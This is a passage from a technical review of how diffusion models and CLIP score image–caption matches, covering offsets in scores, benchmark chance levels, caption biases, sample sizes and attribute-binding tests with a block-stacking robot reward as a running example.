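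The raw score was higher for the correct image in 48% of the pairs in the first set and 51% in the second, where chance would give 50%. It mostly tracked how simple the picture was, with a correlation of about −0.75 with compressed file size, a rough measure of visual complexity. It also had a correlation of 0.999 with the same picture's score without a prompt, so the prompt had almost no effect on the ranking.

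Training the generator on the raw score taught it to draw simpler pictures. On the prompts about objects, the average file shrank from 334 to 213 kilobytes, and the share of correct images fell from 0.69 to 0.47. SOLACE, an earlier model that other researchers had trained on the same kind of score, stayed at 0.69, so the drop isn't inevitable. But the first result confirms that a learning algorithm can find and exploit the offset.

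Lee and colleagues replaced the raw score with log E(no caption) − log E(c), which compares the two terms as a ratio, whereas Krojer and colleagues use a difference. The new score ranked 60% and 63% of the pairs correctly and had almost no correlation with file size. Training on it raised the share of correct images slightly, to 0.71, and improved lettering from 0.63 to 0.70. These gains are real, but the score is noisy, since it misranks about four pairs in ten. The pairs also included many kinds of mistake besides swapped arrangements.

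The ratio and the difference can rank images differently. Suppose a caption lowers the error from 0.200 to 0.190 on a cluttered picture and from 0.080 to 0.073 on a plain one. The cluttered picture has the larger difference (0.010 against 0.007), but the plain one ranks higher by ratio because its error fell by a larger percentage (9% against 5%). If clutter multiplies both errors by the same factor, that factor cancels in the ratio but not in the difference. The likelihood derivation supports the difference, so the ratio has to be justified by how well it works in practice.

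### Zero is not a pass mark

A positive relative score means that the caption made the picture more probable, so zero looks like a natural threshold for success. In *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores*, Yu and Gao (2025) use this threshold to filter generated images. They split a prompt such as "a black car and a white clock" into its objects, compute the relative score for each, and accept the picture only if every object passes. For photographic images, they require the score to be positive at more than 250 positions in the latent for each object.

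This suits the error they mainly wanted to catch, a missing object. The missing-block scene should fail because nothing in it supports "a blue block". The swapped scene contains both a red block and a blue block, so it passes both checks. Scoring the whole caption at once doesn't solve the problem either. In the invented example, image B has a relative score of +0.001 under the goal caption even though its blocks are in the wrong order.

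Yu and Gao save time by reusing predictions that the network made while generating the picture. A photograph has no such predictions to reuse, so the relative score doubles the computing time for a single caption.

Kong and colleagues offer a steadier variant that would be risky as a reward. It drops the true noise from the formula and measures the squared distance between the predictions with and without the caption. Suppose the true noise at one position is 1.0 and the network predicts 0.6 without a caption. A good caption moves the prediction to 1.0 and a misleading one moves it to 0.2. The ordinary relative score is +0.16 for the good caption and −0.48 for the misleading one. The variant is 0.16 for both, because it measures how far the caption moved the prediction, not whether the prediction improved. Kong and colleagues used the variant to choose captions, and it can still help there,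 but a wrong arrangement that clashes strongly with the goal caption could earn a high reward.

### The same offset in CLIP

Contrastive models also give some images higher scores whichever of the two captions is used, even though these models don't predict noise. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) attributes this to the content the two captions share. If one photograph shows blocks more clearly than another, its vector lies closer to every caption about blocks, whatever stacking order the caption describes.

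Their correction, mean-erasure, takes the average of the two caption vectors and removes that direction from each image vector. Call the captions C₁ and C₂, their average M = (C₁ + C₂)/2 and half their difference D = (C₁ − C₂)/2. The scores of an image I are then

I·C₁ = I·M + I·D  and  I·C₂ = I·M − I·D

The first term, I·M, is the offset. It is the same for both captions, so it doesn't affect which caption scores higher for a given image, but it differs between images. The second term determines which caption scores higher. Suppose the correct scene scores 0.24 with caption 1 and 0.22 with caption 2, while the swapped scene scores 0.28 and 0.30. The swapped scene scores higher with both captions because its offset is 0.29, compared with 0.23 for the correct scene. Subtracting the offsets leaves caption 1 with +0.01 for the correct scene and −0.01 for the swapped scene, so caption 1 is matched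 with the correct scene.

The proof that this always works for two images and two captions is short:

1. Caption vectors all have length 1, which makes M and D perpendicular. Removing the direction of M from an image vector therefore leaves I·D as it was.
2. The method then rescales each image vector to length 1. This divides both of that image's scores by the same positive number and can't change which caption wins.
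3. If both images had the right caption to begin with, I·D is positive for the first image and negative for the second. A positive number beats a negative one, so caption 1 goes to the first image, and by the same reasoning caption 2 goes to the second.

Every item that passes the text score therefore also passes the group score. On Winoground, the group score of CLIP ViT-B/32 rises from 9% to 31%, equal to its text score, and four other contrastive models gain 21 to 27 percentage points. The gain is similar on *ColorSwap*, a benchmark in which two objects exchange colours. The same CLIP model rises from 12% to 35.7% there.

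These gains are weaker evidence that CLIP understands arrangements than their size suggests. Anudeep and Poddar calculate that random scores would pass the corrected group score 25% of the time, up from 16.7% before the correction, so 31% is only six points above chance. The correction also never changes the sign of I·D, so wrong caption choices stay wrong. In one Winoground item, the captions differ in who kisses whom, and CLIP prefers the wrong caption for one of the images. Erasure therefore cannot fix this item or the rest of the 69% that fail the text score.

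The correction also needs the actual pair of captions. Erasing the average of an unrelated pair lowered CLIP's group score to 7%, and erasing a prompt that only listed a caption's nouns gave 7.25%. The robot can still use the correction, since the goal caption and its reversal are both known in advance.

The same algebra applies to a diffusion model if the program replaces the no-caption error with the average error under the two captions. The reward is then half of E(reversed caption) − E(goal caption). Without the factor of one half, image A gets +0.004, image B −0.003 and image C −0.001, so the correct scene scores higher than even the close-up. The missing-block scene needs a separate check, because neither caption fits it and the difference between their errors could be positive or negative.

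### Matching whole groups

In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same observation, arguing that the group score understates what models can do. They propose GroupMatch, which compares the two possible ways of pairing the images with the captions and passes an item if the right pairing has the higher total score. In the block example, the right pairing has the lower total error (0.100 + 0.080 = 0.180, against 0.104 + 0.083 = 0.187), so the item passes on raw errors. The offsets don't affect the comparison because each pairing uses every image once, which adds the same amount to both totals.

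On Winoground, the contrastive model SigLIP-B16 gets 10.25% on the group score and 67% on GroupMatch. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gets 69.75% and 91.38%, and Zhu and colleagues describe the second figure as the first result above the human estimate of 85.5%. They also show that briefly training a model on the pairings it chose under GroupMatch can turn those answers into passes on the ordinary group score. Anudeep and Poddar find a related pattern in CLIP. In 60% of the items that fail the image score, the right pairing has the higher total, and the item fails only because of the offset.

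GroupMatch is an easier test, though. Random guessing passes half the time, and the matching relies on each caption belonging to exactly one image. The crowd workers whose answers produced the human score judged each image and caption separately, without that information. An item can even pass when the same caption scores higher for both images. Suppose the first image scores 0.4 with caption 1 and 0.2 with caption 2, and the second scores 0.3 and 0.2. Caption 1 scores higher for both, but the correct pairing still totals 0.6, against 0.5 for the wrong one.

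A reward can't depend on one of the images matching the caption. Early in training, every image in a batch may show the blocks in the wrong order, and a method that has to assign the goal caption to one of them will reward a wrong arrangement.

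## Choosing a benchmark and reading its result

At NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Jeong and colleagues presented the largest comparison so far of diffusion classifiers and contrastive models. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3 against five CLIP models, three from OpenAI and two from OpenCLIP. The 33 tasks come from ten benchmarks, including Winoground. Their formats differ so much that a score of 30% is well above chance on some tasks and well below it on others.

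### The nine other test sets

Five of the nine benchmarks show one picture with several captions. The other four are paired tests like Winoground, for which the last column gives the chance level of the text score.

| Test set | What the wrong caption changes | Format | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR pairs | Colour, shape, size or position of simple rendered solids | 1 picture, 2 captions | 50% |
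| ARO, attributes and relations | Which object has a property, or who does what to whom | 1 picture, 2 captions | 50% |
| ARO, order | The order of the words, by shuffling | 1 picture, 5 captions | 20% |
| SugarCrepe | An object, property or relation, by replacing, swapping or adding | 1 picture, 2 captions | 50% |
| What'sUp, parts A and B | The preposition between two objects | 1 picture, 4 captions | 25% |
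| What'sUp, COCO and GQA photographs | Where one object is, or how two are placed | 1 picture, 2 captions | 50% |
| SPEC | Size, position, number or presence of objects | 1 picture, 2 to 9 captions | 11% to 50% |
| COLA | Which object has which properties | 2 pictures, 2 captions | 25% |
| VisMin | One object, property, relation or number | 2 pictures, 2 captions | 25% |
| EqBen | A small difference between video frames or synthetic images | 2 pictures, 2 captions | 25% |
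| MMVP | A visual detail that CLIP tends to miss | 2 pictures, 2 captions | 25% |

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the chance levels for ARO, SugarCrepe and EqBen. The levels for COLA, VisMin and MMVP follow from the paired format, and those for What'sUp's parts A and B follow from each picture's three wrong captions. The remaining levels are inferences from published results. On SPEC, for example, the weakest method that Jeong and colleagues tried scored 33% on both size tasks, 26% on the relative position of two objects, 11% on position in the frame and 12% on counting. Guessing would produce about these scores if the size tasks had three captions, the relative position task had four, and the other two had nine. If that is right, the 20% that Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored on SPEC's counting task is better than guessing,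 although it would look worse than guessing to someone who assumed four captions.

Some of these sets have known weaknesses. In *BIVLC*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues point out that COLA's captions come from templates and that EqBen's full test set contains very dark or blurry pictures. EqBen's creators have since released a smaller, cleaner subset. MMVP's creators looked for pictures that people can easily tell apart but that CLIP represents with nearly the same vector. A diffusion model that beats CLIP on MMVP may therefore owe part of its lead to this selection.

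What'sUp is the closest match for the block problem, because parts A and B show two objects and vary only how they are placed. Delisle and Perona found that 11% of the pixels change on average between its pictures, compared with about 97% in Winoground and MMVP. Because fewer pixels change in What'sUp, a model has much less opportunity to find the right match through the lighting or background.

COLA, VisMin, EqBen and MMVP could also test choosing the right picture for a caption, which is the ability a reward depends on. Jeong and colleagues reported only results for choosing the right caption for a picture on these benchmarks.

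### When a score is far below chance

A bias toward one caption pushes the text score below chance, just as a bias toward one image does to the image score. A scorer that is insensitive to arrangement but gives a slightly higher score to the wording "a red block on top of a blue block" will choose that caption for both block scenes and fail the item. If this happens on every item, its text score is 0%, even though half of its individual choices are correct.

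Random guessing gives 25% because its two choices are independent. Let d₁ be caption 1's lead over caption 2 on the first picture, and d₂ its lead on the second. The item passes if d₁ is positive and d₂ is negative. For a scorer that knows nothing about arrangement, we can model both leads as bell curves centred on zero, with correlation ρ. The chance of passing is then

P(pass) = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

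With ρ = 0, this gives the 25% expected from guessing. With ρ = 1, the leads are always the same and the result is 0%. A correlation of 0.84 gives 9%, which is roughly what all five CLIP models score on VisMin's relation task. Bad luck can't plausibly explain such a score on a large test, since guessing on 400 items would score between about 21% and 29% in 95 out of 100 runs.

A low text score can still hide some ability, so it helps to know how the failed items failed. These invented scorers show the possibilities:

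| Scorer | Both choices right | Both wrong | Same caption twice | Single choices right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores arrangement, prefers one wording | 9% | 9% | 82% | 50% |
| Notices arrangement a little, prefers one wording | 9% | 1% | 90% | 54% |
| Prefers the wrong arrangement | 9% | 60% | 31% | 24.5% |

The last three scorers have the same text score. Delisle and Perona interpret very low scores on their colour swaps as a sign that contrastive models systematically prefer the wrong assignment, but a strong preference for one caption or one picture would lower the scores just as much. Reporting how often both choices are wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

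One-picture tests can hide such a preference. CLIP ViT-B/32 picks the right What'sUp caption for 92.2% of the pictures that show one object on another, but for only 22.3% of those that show one under another. It apparently scores captions containing "on" higher whatever the picture shows. Its accuracy across all four prepositions in part A is 31%, a little above the 25% expected by chance. When Delisle and Perona rescored What'sUp as a paired test, the same model got a group score of 2.2%, compared with 16.7% for random scores.

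### Captions that give away the answer

A model can also do well on a one-picture test by scoring some captions higher regardless of the picture. In SugarCrepe's two "add" categories, the wrong caption is the right one with an object or a property added, so it is nearly always longer. Anudeep and Poddar found that always choosing the shorter caption scores 98.8% on added objects and 99.1% on added properties. The same rule scores 52.4% and 51.1% on the swap categories, because most swapped captions are exactly as long as the originals.

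Equal length doesn't make the swaps safe, since one caption may still sound more natural. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 benchmarks and tested several of them with models that never saw the pictures. One was LLaMA 2, a language model from Meta that assigns a probability to any text. Another was a captioning model that received only the captions at test time. This table compares them with CLIP on SugarCrepe:

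| SugarCrepe category | CLIP, with pictures | LLaMA 2, captions only | Captioning model, captions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added object | 77.2% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Added property | 68.2% | 93.6% | 99.3% |
| Swapped objects | 61.4% | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Swapped properties | 64.0% | 69.5% | 78.4% |
| Average of all seven categories | 72.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% |

LLaMA 2's score here is the total log-probability of a caption's words. Each extra word lowers the score, so it favours short captions. When Udandarao and colleagues divided it by the number of words, accuracy on added objects dropped from 92.0% to 16.3%. The captioning model's scores already include this division, so a bias towards short captions can't explain them. The captioning model was also trained on COCO, the collection of captioned photographs that supplies SugarCrepe's correct captions, which probably helped it recognise their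 style.

*SugarCrepe* (2023) was an attempt to fix this problem. It reports that two text-only models, one judging grammar and the other common sense, beat all 17 CLIP models tested on nearly every task in three older benchmarks, including ARO. Several other studies found the same weakness in ARO. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that the small language model GPT-2 matches or beats vision-language models on it. Lin and colleagues got 98.6% on ARO's shuffled Flickr captions with a language model that saw no pictures, compared with 60.0% for CLIP. A shuffled caption such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water" is easy to reject without seeing the picture.

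SugarCrepe's creators had a language model write more fluent wrong captions, then filtered the items until the two text-only models did no better than chance. But filtering against one model doesn't prevent another from scoring well. Udandarao and colleagues found that the grammar model used for filtering scored 46.2% on added objects, while a closely related model scored 96.6%.

Paired tests offer better protection, because the more natural-sounding caption is right for only one of the two pictures. Miranda and colleagues turned SugarCrepe into a paired test by generating a second picture for each wrong caption. Open CapPa, a captioning model, had scored 90.6% on the original. At that accuracy, it would choose the right caption for both pictures about 82% of the time if the two choices were independent. It did so only 57.7% of the time (its text score), and its group score of 42.0% was the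 lowest of the seven models tested. Miranda and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards likely captions.

### Scoring the picture instead of the caption

In theory, a caption doesn't get a higher matching score from a diffusion model just for sounding natural. A captioning model estimates p(c | x), the probability of the caption given the picture. This depends on the caption's prior, p(c), so the model can score a caption highly partly because it sounds natural. A diffusion model's score avoids this because it estimates p(x | c), the probability of the picture given the caption, which doesn't depend on the prior.

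Lin and colleagues show how much the prior can matter. They estimated p(c) by giving a captioning model images of pure noise, then divided the model's normal score by that estimate. This correction lowered accuracy on the shuffled Flickr captions from 99.5% to 44.5%. On Winoground, where the paired format penalises a preference for likely captions, it raised the text score of another model, LLaVA-1.5, from 36.3% to 44.3%. The corrected score estimates p(c | x)/p(c), and a diffusion model's relative score estimates the logarithm of the same ratio.

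The published results for diffusion classifiers fit this account. Jeong and colleagues tested the three versions of Stable Diffusion on the shuffled Flickr captions, and the models scored between 18% and 34%, not far from the 20% expected from guessing. If unnatural captions reliably raised the noise-prediction error, these scores should have been much higher. A one-picture test can therefore make a captioning model look better than a diffusion classifier even if both are equally good at recognizing what the picture shows.

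But a trained network is not an ideal probability model, and the wording of a caption can still affect its predictions. Fathi and colleagues tried 12 ways of asking about the colour of a fruit next to another object. Their index of misbinding, which rises when the model picks the other object's colour, ranged from 60.5 to 82.0 on a scale of 100. They did not study caption length or plausibility, so their results don't show whether a diffusion classifier has its own bias towards short or natural captions.

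One way to test whether a classifier could gain accuracy without matching captions to the picture would be to score each benchmark's right and wrong captions on unrelated photographs. It could if the right captions still had lower errors on average. This risk is small for the block captions, because both contain the same words and neither arrangement is much more likely than the other. It is larger for "the horse is eating the grass", because the reversed caption is unnatural and describes a scene that is rarely photographed.

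### How many items are enough

Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 36% on Winoground in the tests by Jeong and colleagues, and the best CLIP model scored 34%. With 400 items, the standard error of the first score is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 400) = 0.024

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 31% to 41%. The difference between the two models is only eight items.

Because both models answered the same questions, a better test would use only the items that exactly one of them got right. Suppose there were 100 such items, and Stable Diffusion got 54 right and CLIP got the other 46. Flipping a fair coin 100 times would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. A benchmark would need about 2,200 items to narrow the interval around a score of 36% to two points either way.

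Breaking a benchmark down by ability leaves even fewer items for each score. Winoground has only 26 items in which the captions swap both objects and relations. Stable Diffusion 2.0 got 14 of them right, or 54%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 71%. *Why is Winoground Hard?* labels items that involve other difficulties, such as unusual pictures or details that are hard to see, and leaves 171 unlabeled. Using only those 171 items measures composition more cleanly, but a score of 36% then has a wider interval, about seven points either way.

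EqBen and MMVP are smaller still once split into tasks. All the EqBen scores that Jeong and colleagues report are multiples of 5%, and all the MMVP scores are multiples of one fifteenth, apart from rounding, so each EqBen task probably has about 20 items and each MMVP task about 15. Seven right out of 15 is 47%, but the interval runs from 25%, which is chance level, to 70%, which is a good result.

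These intervals also assume that the items are independent, but items from the same scene are not. CompoSET has 1,776 items but only 80 base scenes. When Delisle and Perona accounted for this, their intervals became 27% to 71% wider. A test of the robot's reward on 1,000 frames from ten videos would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

### The overall verdict

Jeong and colleagues conclude that diffusion classifiers are better than CLIP at position, about equal on the more complex attribute tasks, and worse at recognising objects and counting. Stable Diffusion 3, the newest model, is much better than the earlier versions at generating complicated scenes, but it averaged 39% to their 43%. Part of that gap may come from using only 30 draws, which held Stable Diffusion 3 back the most on Self-Bench.

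The verdict on position depends on averages that give each task the same weight, whatever its size or chance level. Of the 33 tasks, 14 test position. Four of these come from EqBen and MMVP and probably contain only about 65 items between them. This table gives the averages of the published scores with and without those four, next to the average that guessing would produce:

| Scorer | All 14 position tasks | Without the four smallest |
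|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 42% | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 | 33% to 34% | 35% to 36% |
| Five CLIP models | 27% to 32% | 35% to 36% |
| Guessing | 33% | 36% |

Across all 14 tasks, every version of Stable Diffusion scores higher than every CLIP model. Without the four smallest tasks, the two older versions are level with CLIP, and all of them do about as well as guessing. Only Stable Diffusion 3 keeps a clear lead, so the advantage on position seems specific to that model rather than general to diffusion classifiers.

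## Testing whether properties are assigned to the right objects

The first evidence that a diffusion classifier can bind attributes came from Clark and Jaini in 2023. They used computer-rendered scenes in the style of CLEVR, a set of pictures of simple solids. Each picture showed two objects of different shapes, chosen from cubes, spheres and cylinders. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a gray cube, the tasks look like this:

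| Task | Right caption | Wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | a yellow object | a red object |
| Binding, one object described | a yellow sphere | a gray sphere |
| Binding, both objects described | a yellow sphere and a gray cube | a gray sphere and a yellow cube |

The recognition task is a control, because a model that can't distinguish yellow from red will also fail the binding tasks, and those failures won't be evidence about binding. In both binding tasks, every word of the wrong caption matches something in the picture, so a model that registers only which concepts are present, and not how they are combined, would perform at chance.

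Imagen, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CLIP all did well on recognition, scoring between 85% and 96%. Their scores for captions that described both objects were:

| Properties in the captions | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 100% | 85% | 54% |
| Shape and size | 99% | 63% | 52% |
| Colour and size | 86% | 59% | 48% |
| Shape and position | 74% | 49% | 50% |
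| Colour and position | 72% | 53% | 49% |
| Size and position | 69% | 54% | 51% |

Each task had 1,000 questions, so a model that guesses would score between 47% and 53% about 95 times in 100. CLIP's scores are all close to that range. Imagen is well above it in every row, while Stable Diffusion is clearly above it only on tasks that don't involve position.

Describing only one of the objects made it much harder for the models to match properties to the right objects. Imagen chose the right colour for a given shape 73% of the time and the right shape for a given colour 66% of the time. Stable Diffusion scored 59% and 65% on the same tasks. For all other combinations of properties, both models scored between 48% and 54%.

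Clark and Jaini noticed that Imagen often chose the caption with the larger object's colour, for example "a gray sphere" when the larger object was gray. They suspect that under heavy noise, a caption that names the colour of a large area improves the prediction even if it gives that colour to the wrong shape. Neither caption has this advantage when both name both colours.

A goal caption for the robot should therefore describe both blocks, as "a red block on top of a blue block" does. The blocks have the same shape, so the caption can only link each colour to a position. The closest row in the table is colour and position, where Imagen scored 72% and Stable Diffusion 53%. The perfect score for shape and colour is little evidence about the block problem.

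### Newer models and photographs

Krojer and colleagues also found Stable Diffusion ahead of CLIP on CLEVR in 2023. Two years later, Jeong and colleagues repeated this kind of test with three versions of Stable Diffusion and five CLIP models. Guessing would score 50% on each task:

| CLEVR task | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 medium | Five CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a colour | 84% | 85% | 63% | 94% to 99% |
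| Recognise a shape | 84% | 88% | 59% | 79% to 100% |
| Bind colours, both objects described | 63% | 81% | 57% | 49% to 53% |
| Bind sizes, both objects described | 67% | 61% | 52% | 35% to 70% |
| Bind colour and shape, one object described (two tasks) | 55%, 57% | 57%, 59% | 51%, 51% | 49% to 53% |

The most informative comparison is between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which use the same text network. On colour pairs, the diffusion model scored 81% and the contrastive model 52%, although the contrastive model was better at recognising colours (98% against 85%). Because the text network is the same, the gap on colour pairs must come from how each model relates the text to the picture, or from how it learned to do so.

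Stable Diffusion 2.0 binds colours to objects well without T5, a network trained on text alone. This weakens an explanation Clark and Jaini offered for Imagen's lead over Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is that Imagen encodes captions with T5 while Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text network. T5 may still help, but *ORCA* points out that recent image generators have added it and still attach attributes to the wrong objects. *ORCA* argues that the text encoding contains the necessary information, but that ordinary denoising training doesn't directly reward aligning the encoding with the visual information.

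Stable Diffusion 3's 57% is weak evidence about binding, because the model barely passed the recognition tasks. After Jeong and colleagues adjusted its timestep weights using a small labelled part of the dataset, it scored 98% on CLEVR binding. The model could therefore match properties to objects, but weighting all timesteps equally produced a score that mostly failed to reflect this.

The diffusion models' advantage doesn't extend to size. The best CLIP model scored 70% on size pairs, higher than all three versions of Stable Diffusion, and the worst CLIP model scored 35%. A preference for one wording could explain both scores, since a CLIP model of the same design as the best one scored 52% when Clark and Jaini tested it on their own size pairs.

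Discffusion reached 86% on colour pairs with Stable Diffusion 2.0, even though its formula doesn't use where in the picture the attention falls. So giving the colours to the wrong objects apparently also changes the strength of attention from the picture to the words, at least in these simple scenes.

On photographs, the lead over CLIP is smaller or absent. On COLA, where guessing gives a text score of 25%, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 50%, version 1.5 scored 47% and version 3 scored 43%, while the CLIP models scored 34% to 44%. If the scores came from separate samples, each sample would need about 530 items for the six-point gap between the best diffusion model and the best CLIP model to be clearly larger than chance would produce. On ARO's attribute task, where the wrong caption swaps the properties of two objects in one photograph, the diffusion models scored 56% to 63% and the CLIP models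 61% to 64%.

These COLA scores aren't comparable with those in the benchmark's own paper, *COLA* (2023), which counts an item as correct if each caption scores highest with its own picture.

### Combinations left out of training

A model might bind properties to objects correctly in familiar combinations but not in new ones. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025) tested this with rendered solids in eight colours and four shapes. They fine-tuned each model on some of the 32 combinations and tested it on others. For example, the training pictures might include red spheres and grey cubes but no red cubes.

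They compared a diffusion classifier built on Stable Diffusion with CLIP and ViLT, a vision-language model that processes words and image patches together in one network. All the labels described a single object. For a picture of a yellow cube and a cyan cone, the hardest test offered five:

- the right label, "yellow cube"
- two labels that mix the objects' properties, "cyan cube" and "yellow cone"
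- two labels for other objects

Guessing among all five labels gives 20% accuracy. A model that treats a label as a bag of concepts can rule out the last two but can't tell the correct label from the two mixed ones, so it scores about 33%.

| Test | CLIP | ViLT | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects, five labels, before fine-tuning | 34.3% | 29.1% | 39.3% |
| Two objects, five labels, trained combinations | 76.4% | 99.9% | 51.9% |
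| Two objects, five labels, new combinations | 23.4% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Two objects, no mixed labels, new combinations | 80.2% | 99.3% | 72.8% |
| One object, 32 labels, new combinations | 91.2% | 77.2% | 99.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the diffusion classifier was better than CLIP and ViLT at choosing between the right label and the mixed ones, but worse at rejecting absent objects. 28% of its answers were labels for objects that weren't in the picture. Among its remaining answers, 54% were right, compared with 40% for CLIP and 31% for ViLT. The recognition errors help explain why the classifier looks only slightly better than a bag of concepts when all its answers are counted.

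After fine-tuning, it recognised new combinations almost perfectly when they appeared alone. With two objects, all its errors on new combinations in the five-label test were mixed labels, so the remaining problem was binding. CLIP's fall from 76.4% to 23.4% suggests it had learned to favour its training labels.

The diffusion classifier's 73.0% accuracy should be read with some caution. The classifier did better on new combinations than on trained ones, and Pearson and colleagues suggest this is because the new set contained fewer of the colours it confuses, such as yellow and brown. Adding the mixed labels should also have made the test harder, but the classifier's accuracy hardly changed from 72.8% without them.

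ViLT bound attributes well after fine-tuning, so a model doesn't have to generate images to do this. Before fine-tuning, ViLT did no better than a bag of concepts, even though it processed the picture and the words together. It probably needed both the joint processing and training on examples where the assignment mattered.

### The yellow strawberry

Binding becomes harder when objects have typical colours. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on pictures of two fruits or vegetables side by side, asking for the colour of one. When a lemon was next to an eggplant, CLIP labelled the lemon purple. They named this tendency concept association bias.

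The same bias explains why a model may choose "a yellow strawberry" over "a red strawberry" for the picture of a strawberry and a banana. "Strawberry" already implies red, so adding "red" accounts for little else in the picture, while adding "yellow" accounts for part of the banana. If the model treats a caption as a bag of concepts, the false caption therefore covers more of the picture than the true one.

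The noise-prediction error can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the caption "a red strawberry" gives an error of 40 on the strawberry and 60 on the banana. "A yellow strawberry" might raise the strawberry's error to only 42, because the word "strawberry" still makes red likely, and lower the banana's error to 55. The total falls from 100 to 97, so the diffusion classifier chooses the false caption.

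Yamada and colleagues measure the bias as

CAB = (other − own + 1) / 2

Here "own" is the share of answers that give the object its own colour, and "other" is the share that give it the other object's colour. The score is 0 if every answer is right, 1 if every answer names the other object's colour, and 0.5 if both are equally common. CLIP named the right colour in 1.1% of cases and the other object's colour in 93.2%, so its score was (0.932 − 0.011 + 1) / 2 = 0.96. With only one object in the picture, CLIP named the right colour 93% of the time.

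A CAB score near 0.5 can also come from poor recognition, because a model that always predicts a colour found on neither object scores exactly 0.5. Removing the bias also doesn't make a model match colours to the right objects. When Yamada and colleagues used fruit in unnatural colours, CLIP predicted the right colour 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52% of the time, which is close to choosing between the two at random.

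Fine-tuning can hide the problem in a similar way. Yamada and colleagues added a network on top of CLIP that processes image and text together, and trained it to answer questions about photographs. On natural fruit, the bias fell from 0.96 to 0.37. But on unnaturally coloured fruit, accuracy fell from 44% to 22%, and most answers named a colour that neither object had. The model had apparently learned the usual colours of fruit better, which wouldn't help with blocks that can be any colour.

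### Less bias is not always better binding

Fathi and colleagues applied this test to diffusion classifiers in July 2026. They compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, the same pairing that separates the effect of the scoring method from that of the text network. Their captions described one object and mentioned the other without naming it, as in "a red strawberry and another object". They also tested parts, materials, shapes, sizes and temperatures, with pairs such as a hot coffee and something cold.

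| Property | Right, SD 2 | Right, OpenCLIP | Other object's, SD 2 | Other object's, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural fruit colours | 21.2% | 11.2% | 64.0% | 86.7% |
| Unnatural fruit colours | 61.5% | 61.9% | 33.9% | 36.1% |
| Parts | 11.2% | 9.5% | 16.0% | 60.2% |
| Material | 7.9% | 25.9% | 15.6% | 44.5% |
| Shape | 55.4% | 38.2% | 44.6% | 61.9% |
| Size | 53.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 66.2% |
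| Temperature | 48.7% | 25.8% | 51.3% | 74.2% |

Stable Diffusion has a lower CAB score than OpenCLIP in every row. On natural fruit, the scores are 0.71 for Stable Diffusion and 0.88 for OpenCLIP, but Stable Diffusion still gives the wrong object's colour three times as often as the right one.

Stable Diffusion's lower bias did not come with higher binding accuracy for material, although Fathi and colleagues write that it did in every category. In their table, Stable Diffusion was right about material 7.9% of the time and OpenCLIP 25.9%. About three quarters of Stable Diffusion's answers named a material that neither object had. Even with a single object, it recognised the material only 37% of the time, against OpenCLIP's 64%. Its CAB score for material is lower mainly because it made so many errors of other kinds.

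For shape, size and temperature, the percentages of right and swapped answers add up to about 100%, so these tests effectively offered two choices. With 600 pictures per test, guessing would usually score between 46% and 54%. Stable Diffusion scores slightly above that range for shape and within it for size and temperature. OpenCLIP scores far below it on all three, so it systematically chose the other object's property. Stable Diffusion is therefore less biased than OpenCLIP on these tests, but a robot couldn't learn much from a reward this close to chance.

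The test with unnaturally coloured fruit is the closest match for the blocks, since a block has no typical colour. Both models score about 62% on it. Stable Diffusion's large lead on CLEVR colour pairs came from captions that described both objects fully, which is another reason to name both blocks in the goal caption.

### Where the error and the attention fall

To see where a caption and a picture disagree, Fathi and colleagues ran one denoising step with the caption, turned the result back into an image and subtracted the original. Bright areas on the resulting error map show where the model would change the picture. Their main example shows a carrot and an eggplant, with captions that call the carrot orange, purple or green.

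When the objects had natural colours, the error was concentrated on the eggplant under all three captions, even though the captions were about the carrot. When the colours were unnatural, the error moved to the carrot. This fits the explanation that the word "carrot" already implies orange, so the colour word mainly serves to account for the eggplant. But the error maps don't show directly why the classifier chooses a false caption. The classifier compares total errors between captions, and a region with a large error under every caption may contribute almost nothing to the difference. A map of the difference in error between two captions would test the explanation better.

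The imbalance also depended on the noise level. When both vegetables had their natural colours, the eggplant had more error than the carrot from about timestep 600 upwards, and the gap grew towards 800. Fathi and colleagues used only timesteps 800 to 999 for their binding tests, so the bias they measured may be stronger than over the full range.

The attention maps show which parts of the picture respond to the word "carrot". With "an orange carrot", attention was on the carrot, but the colour word in "a purple carrot" moved it to the eggplant. When the objects had unnatural colours, attention still followed the colour in the caption rather than the object's shape. Fathi and colleagues conclude that this redirection is built into the model's attention mechanism, while the error pattern depends on learned associations. The classifier was still right 61.5% of the time with unnatural colours,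 so misdirected attention doesn't determine which caption the classifier chooses.

A full reconstruction gives more direct evidence that a property can end up on the wrong object. Fathi and colleagues took a picture of a table and a round clock and ran the whole denoising process with the caption "a square table and another object". Square forms appeared on the clock, while the table hardly changed. Without the word "square", the clock stayed as it was. This is only one scene, but in it the network applied a word to an object the caption never named.

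## Testing spatial relations and counting

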